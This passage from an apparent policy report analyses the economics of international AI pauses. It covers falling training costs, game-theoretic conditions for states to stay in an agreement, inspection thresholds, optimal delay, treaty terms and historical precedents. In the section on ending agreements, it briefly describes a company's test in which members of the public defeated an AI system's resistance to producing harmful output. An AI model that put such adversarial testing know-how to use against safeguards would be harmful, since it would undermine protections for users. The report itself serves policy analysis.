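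Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion to train, a figure invented for illustration, on the day a joint pause begins. The table shows the cost of training an equally capable model later if chips improve by 49 percent a year, at three different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Years into the pause | Better chips only | Algorithms 2× a year | Algorithms 3× a year | Algorithms 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
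| 1 | $670 million | $340 million | $220 million | $67 million |
| 2 | $450 million | $110 million | $50 million | $4.5 million |
| 3 | $300 million | $38 million | $11 million | $300,000 |
| 5 | $140 million | $4.3 million | $560,000 | $1,400 |

The last figure is hard to believe. If costs fell at the rate Karpathy found for GPT-2, which partly reflects cheaper hardware, the model would cost about $10 million after five years. Even that is a small sum for a government. Without a pause, a frontier model would cost about $525 billion by then if current growth continued. These figures cover only computing, and experienced researchers probably won't get cheaper nearly as fast.

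Using AI gets cheaper as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If a pause lets states keep using existing models, falling prices make staying in the pause more attractive, because hospitals and factories get more from the AI they already have. Falling prices also make it cheaper to use those models for secret research.

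### The condition for staying in

A state has reason to stay only if, at every later date:

remaining benefits + expected punishment ≥ gain from leaving

All three terms are present values on that date. The remaining benefits are the payments still to come and the danger the state avoids while others hold back. Money it has already received doesn't count, because it keeps that money whether or not it reneges.

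Suppose a state could break a pause to build a frontier model worth 50 to it. Building the model would cost 100 on the first day, and that cost falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. The state's remaining benefits stay at 30, and for the moment there is no punishment for breaking the pause.

| Years into the pause | Cost of building | Gain from leaving | Remaining benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −50 | 30 |
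| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 16 | 34 | 30 |
| 3 | 6 | 44 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 49 | 30 |

The condition fails late in the second year. A one-year pause would hold without the threat of punishment, but a ten-year pause would need remaining benefits and punishment to total about 50. The gain from leaving levels off once AI costs almost nothing to build. After that, further cost reductions hardly change this state's temptation to leave, but they bring more states and companies within reach of the frontier.

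If AGI is far off, restraint has to last longer, which gives the cost of developing AI more time to fall. The state also discounts the prize less as AGI approaches, which makes leaving the agreement more tempting. The agreement ends if the condition for staying in it fails in even one year. If the chance of that is 5 percent each year, the agreement has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty.

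A high discount rate weakens the fear of punishment, because sanctions usually arrive well after the breach. Suppose the state in the table would suffer a loss of 40 five years after leaving. That loss is worth 34 at the moment of leaving to a government that discounts at 3 percent, 24 at 10 percent and 10 at 28 percent, the rate used earlier for a leader who may soon lose office. Late in the pause, the punishment has to be worth about 20 to keep the state in. It would deter the first two governments but not the leader. If the same loss came after three months, even the leader would count it as 37. (Impatience can also help an agreement, if the prize for leaving is years away and the payments for staying arrive now.)

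In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) express the condition as the chance of winning that a cheater would need. They assume that winning an AI race would be worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that a race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Reneging is then worthwhile only if moving first gives a state more than a 74 percent chance of winning (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9)). If winning were worth twice as much as cooperating, the threshold would fall to 56 percent. Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, so the true thresholds may be lower.

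Quick detection keeps the cheater's chance of winning the race near one-half, because the rival can respond before falling far behind. Cheaper AI presumably raises that chance, since a secret programme can get further before anyone notices.

### How a follower catches a paused leader

Gan's model from November 2026 gives dates for this process. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months, and either could secretly restart.

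The follower can advance through its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. But if the leader stops advancing, the follower has less left to learn as the gap narrows. It has to close the rest of the gap mainly through its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

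If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the speed of diffusion divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. With u at 3.9 and δ at 0.132, the result is 12 months. The full model gives the same result with a lower δ because research can speed up in it.

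While both countries comply, the gap in capability doesn't change, but they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating after one year therefore has the same capability as before but does research twice as fast, or four times as fast if it waits two years. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls by less than half each year because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

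This calculation counts only the growth in computing power. Any progress in algorithms during the pause would probably shorten the catch-up time further.

### Four payoffs and two limits on monitoring

The payoffs use the earlier values of 1 for survival and 4 for strategic control. A country that breaks out gets all the control. If both countries race or both pause, they share it equally. In each calculation, the first number is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the last is the amount subtracted for developing or pausing.

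| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The country advances and its rival doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each get a payoff of 1.0, although both would prefer a joint pause.

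Gan measures monitoring (m) by the rate at which inspectors would detect a secret programme, in findings per month. If they find it while the rival can still respond, the rival restarts and both countries race. The threat to restart is credible because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 otherwise. Compliance pays 2.5, so monitoring deters cheating if:

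2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5

The left side is what a cheater expects to gain over an open race, and the right side is what a compliant country gains. The response window (w) is the number of months in which a rival can still act. Solving for m gives the lower limit on monitoring:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

With a window of 12 months, that is about 0.032 findings a month.

The upper limit on m exists because monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. So m can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The lower limit rises as the window shrinks, and the two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, the last date at which cooperation can be supported.

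| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it | Advantage over racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but the countries would rather race than pay for inspections. Even before month 18.9, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

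The monitoring in this example makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of getting away with it. A government that wanted at least an even chance of catching a breakout in time would need 0.058 findings a month from the first day, which is slightly more monitoring than either country would pay for.

### What would make cooperation last longer

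Gan finds two changes that extend the date considerably. One is to commit the follower to as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In his simulations of a 36-month pause, this cuts the chance of catastrophe by 32 percent. Applying the same cut to the game reduces the danger of a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises its payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes slightly less tempting, and both countries will pay slightly more for monitoring. They can then manage with a response window of 5.44 months, which keeps cooperation supportable until month 25.5. Verifying the safety research adds to the cost of monitoring, but the date still moves later if the increase is less than 27 percent.

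The other change halves the cost of monitoring, so the countries can afford twice as much of it. They then need a window of only 3.45 months and can sustain cooperation through month 31.8. The model stops there because the rest of the 36-month pause is too short for a follower to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin.

Both results suggest that money spent on inspection technology before a pause could be worth more than extra payments during it. But even 31.8 months is far short of the five-year pause Plan A proposes.

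### Testing the date

The date depends heavily on the values assumed for survival and control. If control is worth 5 instead of 4, the last date moves to about month 14, and if it is worth 3, to about month 30. A government that sees AI as the key to world power will therefore be tempted to leave much sooner than one that mainly wants to survive.

Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement last longer, because it can weaken the leader's threat to restart the race if the other side cheats. Gan also runs the game with the risks from his simulations, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart such a race, so the threat isn't credible. Safety research during the pause makes restarting less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28 percent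 risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

The main result leaves out discounting. If a programme runs secretly for a year before inspectors find it, an impatient government cares less about being caught, so deterring it takes more monitoring. Gan therefore describes his dates as the latest possible for the chosen inputs. Accounting for discounting should change the dates most for governments whose leaders expect to lose office soon.

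The date assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, and it is too early if that assumption is wrong. A follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen frontier, but in the simulation the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat. The assumption would be reasonable if a lead of a few months were enough to win a war or disable a rival's programme.

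Chip growth may be slower than the model assumes, which would make the agreement last longer. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, not every six, and a pause might discourage companies from buying more chips. The table shows how other changes affect the date.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
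|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes the leader two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 percent of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |
| The leader would win 45 percent of control | 25.7 |
| The follower gets 61 percent of its early progress from diffusion, not 81 | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
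| The leader's own secret programme also speeds up as chips accumulate | 12.4 |
| Full-speed development to the final milestone takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Analysts should not treat month 18.9 as a forecast. The direction of the result seems more reliable, since catch-up time falls in every version where the follower starts behind. Countries that are more alike also have less time to respond to each other. Using a different method, Roussel and colleagues reach the compatible result that the temptation to race is greatest when two states are almost level.

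### What to watch from year to year

The visible gap between two countries' AI systems is a poor guide to how long an agreement will last. In Gan's example, the gap stays the same for two years, while the advantage of cooperating over racing starts at 0.64, falls by more than half in the first year, and is below zero by the end of the second. An analyst should therefore recalculate that advantage at least once a year, using current estimates for the items below.

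| What to measure | A sign that temptation is rising |
|---|---|
| Computing power needed to match the frozen frontier | It falls towards what unmonitored groups of chips can provide |
| Chips produced, compared with chips that inspectors can locate | The difference grows, or a state keeps inspectors out of its military data centres |
| The follower's own research | It relies more on its own chips and less on foreign discoveries |
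| Time needed to build a data centre in secret | It falls below the time needed to detect one and respond |
| Benefits the state still expects | Most payments are behind it, or its trade with the other members is shrinking |
| What officials believe | They become more confident that AGI is possible, or less afraid of it |

Unmonitored chips matter more when developers can train one model across many small sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that such distributed training could get around limits on the size of any single cluster. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on doing it efficiently, so an analyst can follow much of the progress.

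Epoch AI says companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, but Finke cites a frontier facility that took only about four months. That is shorter than any catch-up time in Gan's main example, so a follower could add a new facility before a slow-moving leader responded.

Trade matters because a treaty may have little else to enforce it. Finke concludes that reputation would be the main reason to comply with an agreement in which no member can switch off another's AI. A state that trades heavily with the other members has more to lose from a bad reputation than one already under sanctions.

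Officials' beliefs can raise the temptation to renege even when costs don't change. Roussel and colleagues find that greater certainty about how to build superintelligence encourages racing. They also describe a case they call subversion, in which the leader fears catastrophe enough to pause, but the follower sees a small chance to overtake and keeps going. In that case, the leader's continued compliance is not evidence that the follower will comply.

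An analyst shouldn't expect a clear warning. Barnett argues that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which AI system could automate the research needed to build a dangerous successor. A breakout may also be impossible to undo, because a state that has trained a forbidden model can't prove that it has deleted every copy. A payer should therefore respond while the estimated advantage of staying is still comfortably positive, for instance by funding better inspections or offering payments that rise over time.

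### Slowing the fall in cost

States can also slow the fall in AI's cost by restricting AI research, chips or both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues for restricting both, because if only one is limited, AI can still improve through the other.

If algorithms improved threefold each year but chips stopped improving, the $1 billion model would cost about $4 million after five years. If research stopped and chips kept improving, it would cost about $140 million. Restricting research therefore does more to keep frontier AI expensive than restricting chip improvements, unless algorithmic progress is much slower than most estimates suggest.

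Restrictions on research are also harder to enforce. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some, ideally limited to work that makes AI more capable in general or undermines the other controls. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and the restrictions would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

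Chip restrictions work mainly by controlling how many chips exist and where they are. Barnett proposes moving all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and sending new chips only there. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, so states can track new chips more easily than they can find those already sold, and they will have more to find the longer they wait.

Limits on chips may slow research too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past took a lot of computing power to develop and test. If future advances are similar, a state with few chips would struggle to find them even if its researchers were free to try.

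A leader can also gain time by protecting its own discoveries. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it only to 13.3 months. The comparison doesn't account for either policy's cost or feasibility.

Chips that accumulate during a pause remain a danger if the agreement fails. Aarne and Petrie warn that under an agreement that relies only on inspections, members keep large amounts of unrestricted computing power that they could immediately use for frontier training. Chips with built-in restrictions could prevent this, but a state that found a way around the restrictions would gain a large advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted. Buying fewer chips would reduce the danger under either system,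 but would also leave less computing power for the permitted uses of AI that help make a pause tolerable.

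## Choosing how long restraint should last

Most of the prices so far have been for giving up frontier AI until somebody builds AGI. Governments would probably accept a limited term more readily, and it should cost the payer less. The saving depends on whether everyone stops or only the recipient does.

### What delay costs

A joint pause that stops all progress towards AGI for n years delays the prize by n years. A state that was certain to win the prize loses this share of its present value:

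1 − e^(−rn)

A five-year pause reduces the present value of the prize by about 14 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent and by 39 percent at 10 percent. A leader who discounts at 28 percent loses 75 percent, but of a much smaller present value. If AGI is six years away and the prize will be worth 100 when it arrives, the pause lowers its present value by 14 for that leader and by 12 for a state that discounts at 3 percent.

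In return, the pause gives researchers more time for safety work, which is worth most if AGI would otherwise have arrived during the term. In an invented example, a leading state with a prize of 100 and a discount rate of 3 percent considers a five-year joint pause from the start of 2027. The extra safety work is worth 20 to the state today if AGI would have arrived in those five years, and nothing if it would have arrived later, because researchers would have had the time anyway. The table applies these values to the near, middle and late views used earlier to estimate a government's timeline.

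| Government's view | Chance of AGI within the term | Cost of delay | Danger avoided | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 82% | 12.6 | 16.4 | −3.8 |
| Middle | 42% | 10.5 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Late | 6% | 5.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The government that expects AGI soon would join without payment. The one that expects it late loses least from the delay but needs the largest payment, because it sees almost no danger in the next five years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, even the government that expects AGI soon would want a payment of about 14.

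In an abstention deal, the leading states keep developing AI, so AGI arrives on the same date. Under a five-year term, the recipient loses five years of catching up. The next table compares that term with permanent restraint for the patient latecomer used earlier (r = 3 percent, k = 0.1), assuming the state can resume catching up at its old rate when the term ends.

| AGI arrives in | Price of five years | Price of permanent restraint |
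|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 29 | 29 |
| 10 years | 18 | 47 |
| 24 years | 3 | 44 |

A short term of restraint is a bargain for the payer if the recipient expects AGI to be far off. A sunset clause ends the obligation on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, but it saves the payer nothing if the recipient expects AGI before that date.

### Bostrom's estimate of the best delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates how long humanity should wait before launching superintelligence, counting only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that a successful launch would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. If the only choice were between launching now and never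 launching, launching would lengthen people's lives on average as long as the chance of failure was below 97 percent.

Waiting gives safety research time to reduce that chance, but about one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. These assumptions lead to a simple rule. The best time to launch is when the chance of failure has fallen to:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (s + m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and r is the discount rate. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and, without discounting, p is 19 percent. At that level of risk, another year of research would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year and miss an 81 percent chance of a much longer life, which offsets the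 gain from waiting.

The delays in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume a 50 percent risk from launching today. The last column follows from the rule, with an adjustment in the third row for a better life after the launch.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Discount rate of 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Discount rate of 3%, and life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |

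Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay. If superintelligence only makes life longer, most of the benefit comes centuries from now, so a high discount rate removes much of the reason to hurry. If it also makes life better from the first day, an impatient person wants that improvement soon. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the same equations give a delay of about 15 years in the first case and 4 years in the second. An impatient government might therefore support a long pause or oppose any pause, depending on what it expects from AGI.

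Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the best delay. With a 50 percent initial risk and no discounting, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, because too many people would die before the risk fell noticeably. The best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10 percent a year, but 3.9 years if it removes 50 percent, because the danger soon becomes small.

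Bostrom also considers when a pause should begin. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50 percent, and safety work removes 10 percent of that risk each year until AGI arrives. The best plan in that case is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists, before deploying it widely. A pause long before AGI would use up people's patience while safety research was slower.

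*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, recommends stopping much earlier. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would make the agreement much more intrusive. Bostrom's late pause is more attractive if developers can safely contain a finished system while they study it. Governments negotiating an international agreement can't assume this, because each would have to trust its rivals to contain their systems.

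### Objections to the model

Most of the criticism in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that its model gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out. One reader recalculated the results for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. With a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly safety progress, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and those people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

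Bostrom replied that he sees this narrow view as one part of a more complicated ethical position, not as a complete guide to what to do, and that it is worth working out separately. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the reader's result shows that a little concern for the future is enough to change the answer from months to a decade.

Other readers pointed out that many people care more about their children's survival than about extending their own lives. Bostrom answered that people also have parents, whose interests favour an earlier launch. He accepts that a medical breakthrough that extended life without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. Another reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and Bostrom replied that progress has been slow so far.

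A larger problem for pricing restraint is that the model treats humanity as a single decision-maker. A government cares mainly about its own citizens, and it may gain from AGI at a rival's expense or lose because a rival builds it first. The model can help estimate how long a joint pause a cautious government might want, but it is little help in estimating what a latecomer would demand in return for stopping alone.

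### Three proposed terms

Plan A, the recommendation in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, spreads restraint over about a decade. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance slowly to the level of top human experts, pause development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. But the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, remained unsolved, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

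The MIRI draft's restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, with no fixed end date, and that could take decades. Possible signs that this point had been reached include several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious AI project under global monitoring. The draft says a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. Leaders could end a long halt early if they later judged a shorter one acceptable.

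Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A member could leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it, such as a country outside the agreement starting to catch up.

The table shows what a state that was certain to win the prize would lose from each delay. The 20-year figure for the MIRI draft is only an illustration.

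| Proposal | Delay | Share of prize lost at 3% | Share lost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | 5 years | 14% | 39% |
| Finke, with the extension | 7 years | 19% | 50% |
| Plan A | 10 years | 26% | 63% |
| MIRI draft | 20 years | 45% | 86% |

These are upper estimates, because some progress would continue under all three proposals. Plan A in particular would keep many of AI's benefits. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, according to the same interview summary, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

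A long term is also worth less if the agreement may not last that long. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's designers see about a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6.5 percent a year. An agreement signed in 2029 would then have roughly an even chance of reaching 2040 intact, and a twenty-year agreement would have a 27 percent chance of staying intact for its full term.

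Some supporters of restraint would still prefer a longer delay. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant suggested restricting the supply of computing power much more heavily while letting algorithms improve, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. Replying to similar suggestions, AI Futures Project authors said that a longer halt is a serious alternative and might even be better than Plan A. The choice depends mainly on how long governments can maintain a deal and whether safety researchers need more capable AI to make progress.

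### Grading the ways to end an agreement

Finke compares seven ways of relaxing or ending restraint by their accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty, and precedent. A method is accurate if it ends restraint when the danger has actually fallen, and verifiable if everyone can tell whether that time has come. It respects sovereignty if it leaves a state a realistic way out, and it has precedent if earlier treaties have used it successfully.

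| Method | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
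| Conditions to be set later | – | – | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only method with high accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but it is hard to write into a treaty. A council of experts could judge whether AI was safe enough, but governments might not accept its view of how much risk to take. A narrower test would be easier to check, such as requiring an AI system that resists every attempt to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a company's test in which no paid tester succeeded on all ten tasks in about 3,000 combined hours. When the company opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

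Counting incidents has different weaknesses. Anyone who wants the restrictions to continue could deliberately cause an incident, and a lack of accidents under a strict limit is weak evidence of what would happen without the limit.

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. "No stated ending" gets a high grade for verifiability because the agreement ends only when all members consent, which is easy to observe. But members can refuse consent for reasons unrelated to safety.

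Finke's own recommendation resembles the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study damage to the ozone layer before accepting binding limits. AI develops faster, so Finke would impose the limits at once and leave only the conditions for lifting them to be decided later.

Somebody also has to decide whether AI development meets the conditions. The forum critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for this, so disputes would go to the American and Chinese presidents, who would bargain and threaten until one gave way. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had considered adding more structure, that it would welcome a better design, and that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a condition gives a payer little protection if the recipient can declare it met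 at will.

### The record of past treaties

The eight international agreements that Finke examined set an end date, allow members to leave, or do both, but none ends when the danger has passed.

| Agreement | Term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years, with two years' notice to end it | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, followed by a decision on extension | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
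| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | The parties extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 10 to 15 years for the main limits on enrichment | The United States left in 2018 |

The Washington Naval Treaty is a close parallel because it capped the size of warships that countries had not yet built. It slowed naval competition for over a decade despite several violations. But any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving notice, and Japan did so as soon as it wanted more than the treaty allowed.

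The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best example of a fixed term that led to something longer. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses it to explain why states choose limited terms when they are uncertain. In the 1960s, countries such as West Germany and Italy were reluctant to sign permanently because they didn't know how much the treaty would restrict their civilian nuclear industries, or whether it would make them safer. A 25-year term let them find out before deciding whether to continue. In Koremenos's account, states accept the trouble of renegotiating because they fear being stuck with a bargain that turns out badly. A limited term is less useful if states expect to learn little during it, or if renegotiation is very difficult.

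This reasoning applies strongly to AI, because a government that signs in 2027 could learn a great deal about timelines by 2032. The nuclear precedent is less reassuring about whether states would stay in. By 1995 most members had no nuclear programme they wanted to restart, whereas a state leaving an AI pause might find frontier AI cheaper and more valuable than when it joined.

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Obama administration hoped to negotiate a stronger successor well before it expired, but Russia wanted to keep its large stock of shorter-range weapons. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In Truthdig's *Trump on START Nuke Treaty*, President Trump says, "If it expires, it expires," and promises a better agreement. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) argues for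 keeping the limits for one more year, during which the United States could continue planning its response to China's nuclear build-up. The treaty expired without a replacement or a short extension, though an extension would have had few drawbacks.

The Iran deal had staggered sunset clauses. Critics said Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally build a large enrichment programme. Supporters said the delay was valuable and gave diplomats time to negotiate something longer. The deal broke down before this dispute could be settled, because the United States left years before the main enrichment limits were due to expire. A leader who regards a distant expiry date as a fatal flaw may abandon an agreement before that date arrives.

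An unlimited term doesn't guarantee lasting restraint either. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. An exit clause can matter more than the official length. Under Finke's proposal, a state that can plausibly claim extraordinary events is firmly committed for only four months at a time, so paying it five years' compensation at the start would be a large risk.

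### How fixed terms fail

If restraint ends on a fixed date, everyone knows when to be ready. Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing to expand. They might order chips, build data centres and recruit researchers without breaking any rule on training. Bostrom fears that computing power and algorithms could improve during a pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Five years of restraint would then delay AGI by less than five years, and society would have less time to adapt to each advance. The parties could limit such preparations too, but that would make the agreement harder to enforce.

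The end date may also fall just before AGI. Negotiators choose it years in advance, using forecasts that can shift by two years in a few months. If the progress allowed under the restrictions has brought AI close to AGI by then, the restrictions will end when they are most needed.

A leading state also loses more by renewing a pause than by joining it, because AGI is closer by then. Suppose AGI was ten years away when the state joined a five-year joint pause and is only one year away when the pause expires. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the state would lose 14 from another five-year delay, compared with 10 from the first. At 10 percent, it would lose 36, compared with 14. The state might accept less in return for renewing if it had also become more worried about the danger, but it would have a strong reason to hide that worry during the talks.

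A state can threaten to let the agreement lapse unless it gets a larger payment, even if the burden of restraint hasn't changed. This threat works best when every party must consent to renewal. Finke's proposal is vulnerable to it because a member that wants to be free after five years can reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests letting a subset of members approve the next phase. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let a majority decide on extension, so no single state could block it. A majority of small states could hardly bind the United States or China, but a rule that restraint continues unless several members vote to end it would weaken individual threats.

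Bostrom warns, however, that repeated extensions could turn a brief moratorium into a permanent ban that nobody chose, because leaders who dislike taking an immediate risk can always find a reason to wait another year. A recipient that fears this will price a five-year pause as if it were much longer.

### Matching the term to the timeline

Conditions avoid some of these problems because they respond to what people learn. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model and makes the launch depend on the results. In one scenario, the average delay after AGI becomes possible falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 because people can launch sooner when the tests go well. In another, it rises from 1.3 years to 3.2 because bad results justify waiting. The tests improve the outcome in both scenarios, but only by 1 to 3 percent, partly because he assumes they are infrequent and rather weak.

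The drawback is that nobody knows how long the restraint will last, though this uncertainty can reduce a leading state's average loss. Suppose a joint pause has an even chance of lasting 3 or 20 years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the state loses 56 percent of the prize on average, compared with 68 percent for a pause of exactly 11.5 years. An impatient state gains more from the chance of an early end than it loses from the risk of a late one. A maximum length would reduce the loss further, but it could end restraint before AI was safe.

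If the parties expect AGI within a few years, they should probably combine a short minimum term with conditions for ending restraint. The minimum prevents an immediate argument about whether AI is already safe enough. After that, restraint would continue by default, so a missed deadline or stalled negotiation wouldn't restart the race. The parties also need to fund inspections from the start, because in Gan's main example cooperation can't be sustained beyond month 18.9, regardless of the treaty's terms.

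Fixed, renewable terms seem better suited to long timelines. Safety conditions written in 2027 may make little sense for the AI of 2050, and a strict pause could come too early. Bostrom warns that people who decide a pause was pointless will be less willing to accept one later, when it would be useful. Renewable terms also let the payer in an abstention deal postpone most of the cost. If AGI is 24 years away, the patient latecomer would ask for 3 for the first five-year term, 5, 11 and 20 for the next three, and 29 for the last four years. In present value, these payments add up to 44, the same as the price of permanent restraint today. The payer saves nothing if it renews every time, but it can stop paying if the recipient falls out of the race or the danger turns out to be small.

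When the parties disagree about timelines, a fixed term can make a deal possible. Suppose a payer expects AGI in six years and would lose 60 if the patient latecomer reached the frontier. It would pay up to 23 for permanent restraint. The latecomer expects AGI in 24 years and would ask for 44, so there is no deal. But the payer would offer up to 18 for five years of restraint, and the latecomer would ask for only 3. This deal works because the payer thinks those five years cover most of the time that matters, while the latecomer thinks it hardly needs them.

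The parties could add conditions for an early review, in case evidence during the term settles the disagreement. But the payer shouldn't count on a renewal, since the deal in this example exists only because the two governments disagree. If both sides agree after five years that AGI is one year away, the latecomer will ask for 9 to stay out for good, and the payer will offer less than 6. If they agree instead that it is 19 years away, the latecomer will ask for 5 to stay out another five years, and the payer will offer about 3. The payer should therefore sign only if five years of restraint are worth the money without a second term.

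## Tying compensation to observed AI progress

The size of a fixed payment depends on a forecast of AI progress. If AI advances faster than the parties expected, the recipient may have accepted too little, and if progress stalls, the payer may have spent money to prevent something that was never going to happen. A milestone contract ties part of the compensation to an observable level of AI progress, and payments begin, rise or fall when AI reaches that level. The parties have to agree on the amounts and the milestone, but not on when AI will reach it.

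### A sample contract

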